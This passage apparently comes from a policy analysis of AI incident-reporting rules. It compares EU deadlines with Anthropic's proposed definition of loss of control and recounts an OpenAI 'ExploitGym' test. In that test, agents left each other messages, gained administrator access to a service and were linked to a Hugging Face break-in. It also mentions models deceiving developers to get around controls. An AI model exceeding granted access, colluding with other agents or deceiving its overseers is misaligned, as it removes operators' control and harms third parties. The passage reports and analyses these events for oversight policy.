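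The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. The European Commission's text gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Anthropic's proposal, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer could dispute whether the Hugging Face break-in met those conditions.

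OpenAI had warnings that a narrow definition of a reportable incident would have excluded. Agents were already leaving messages for one another in May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the software service, and the next day staff linked suspicious activity there to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the test. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing three days later. If near misses had been reportable from 27 June, a five-day deadline would have expired on 2 July, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, when the attack was already under way.
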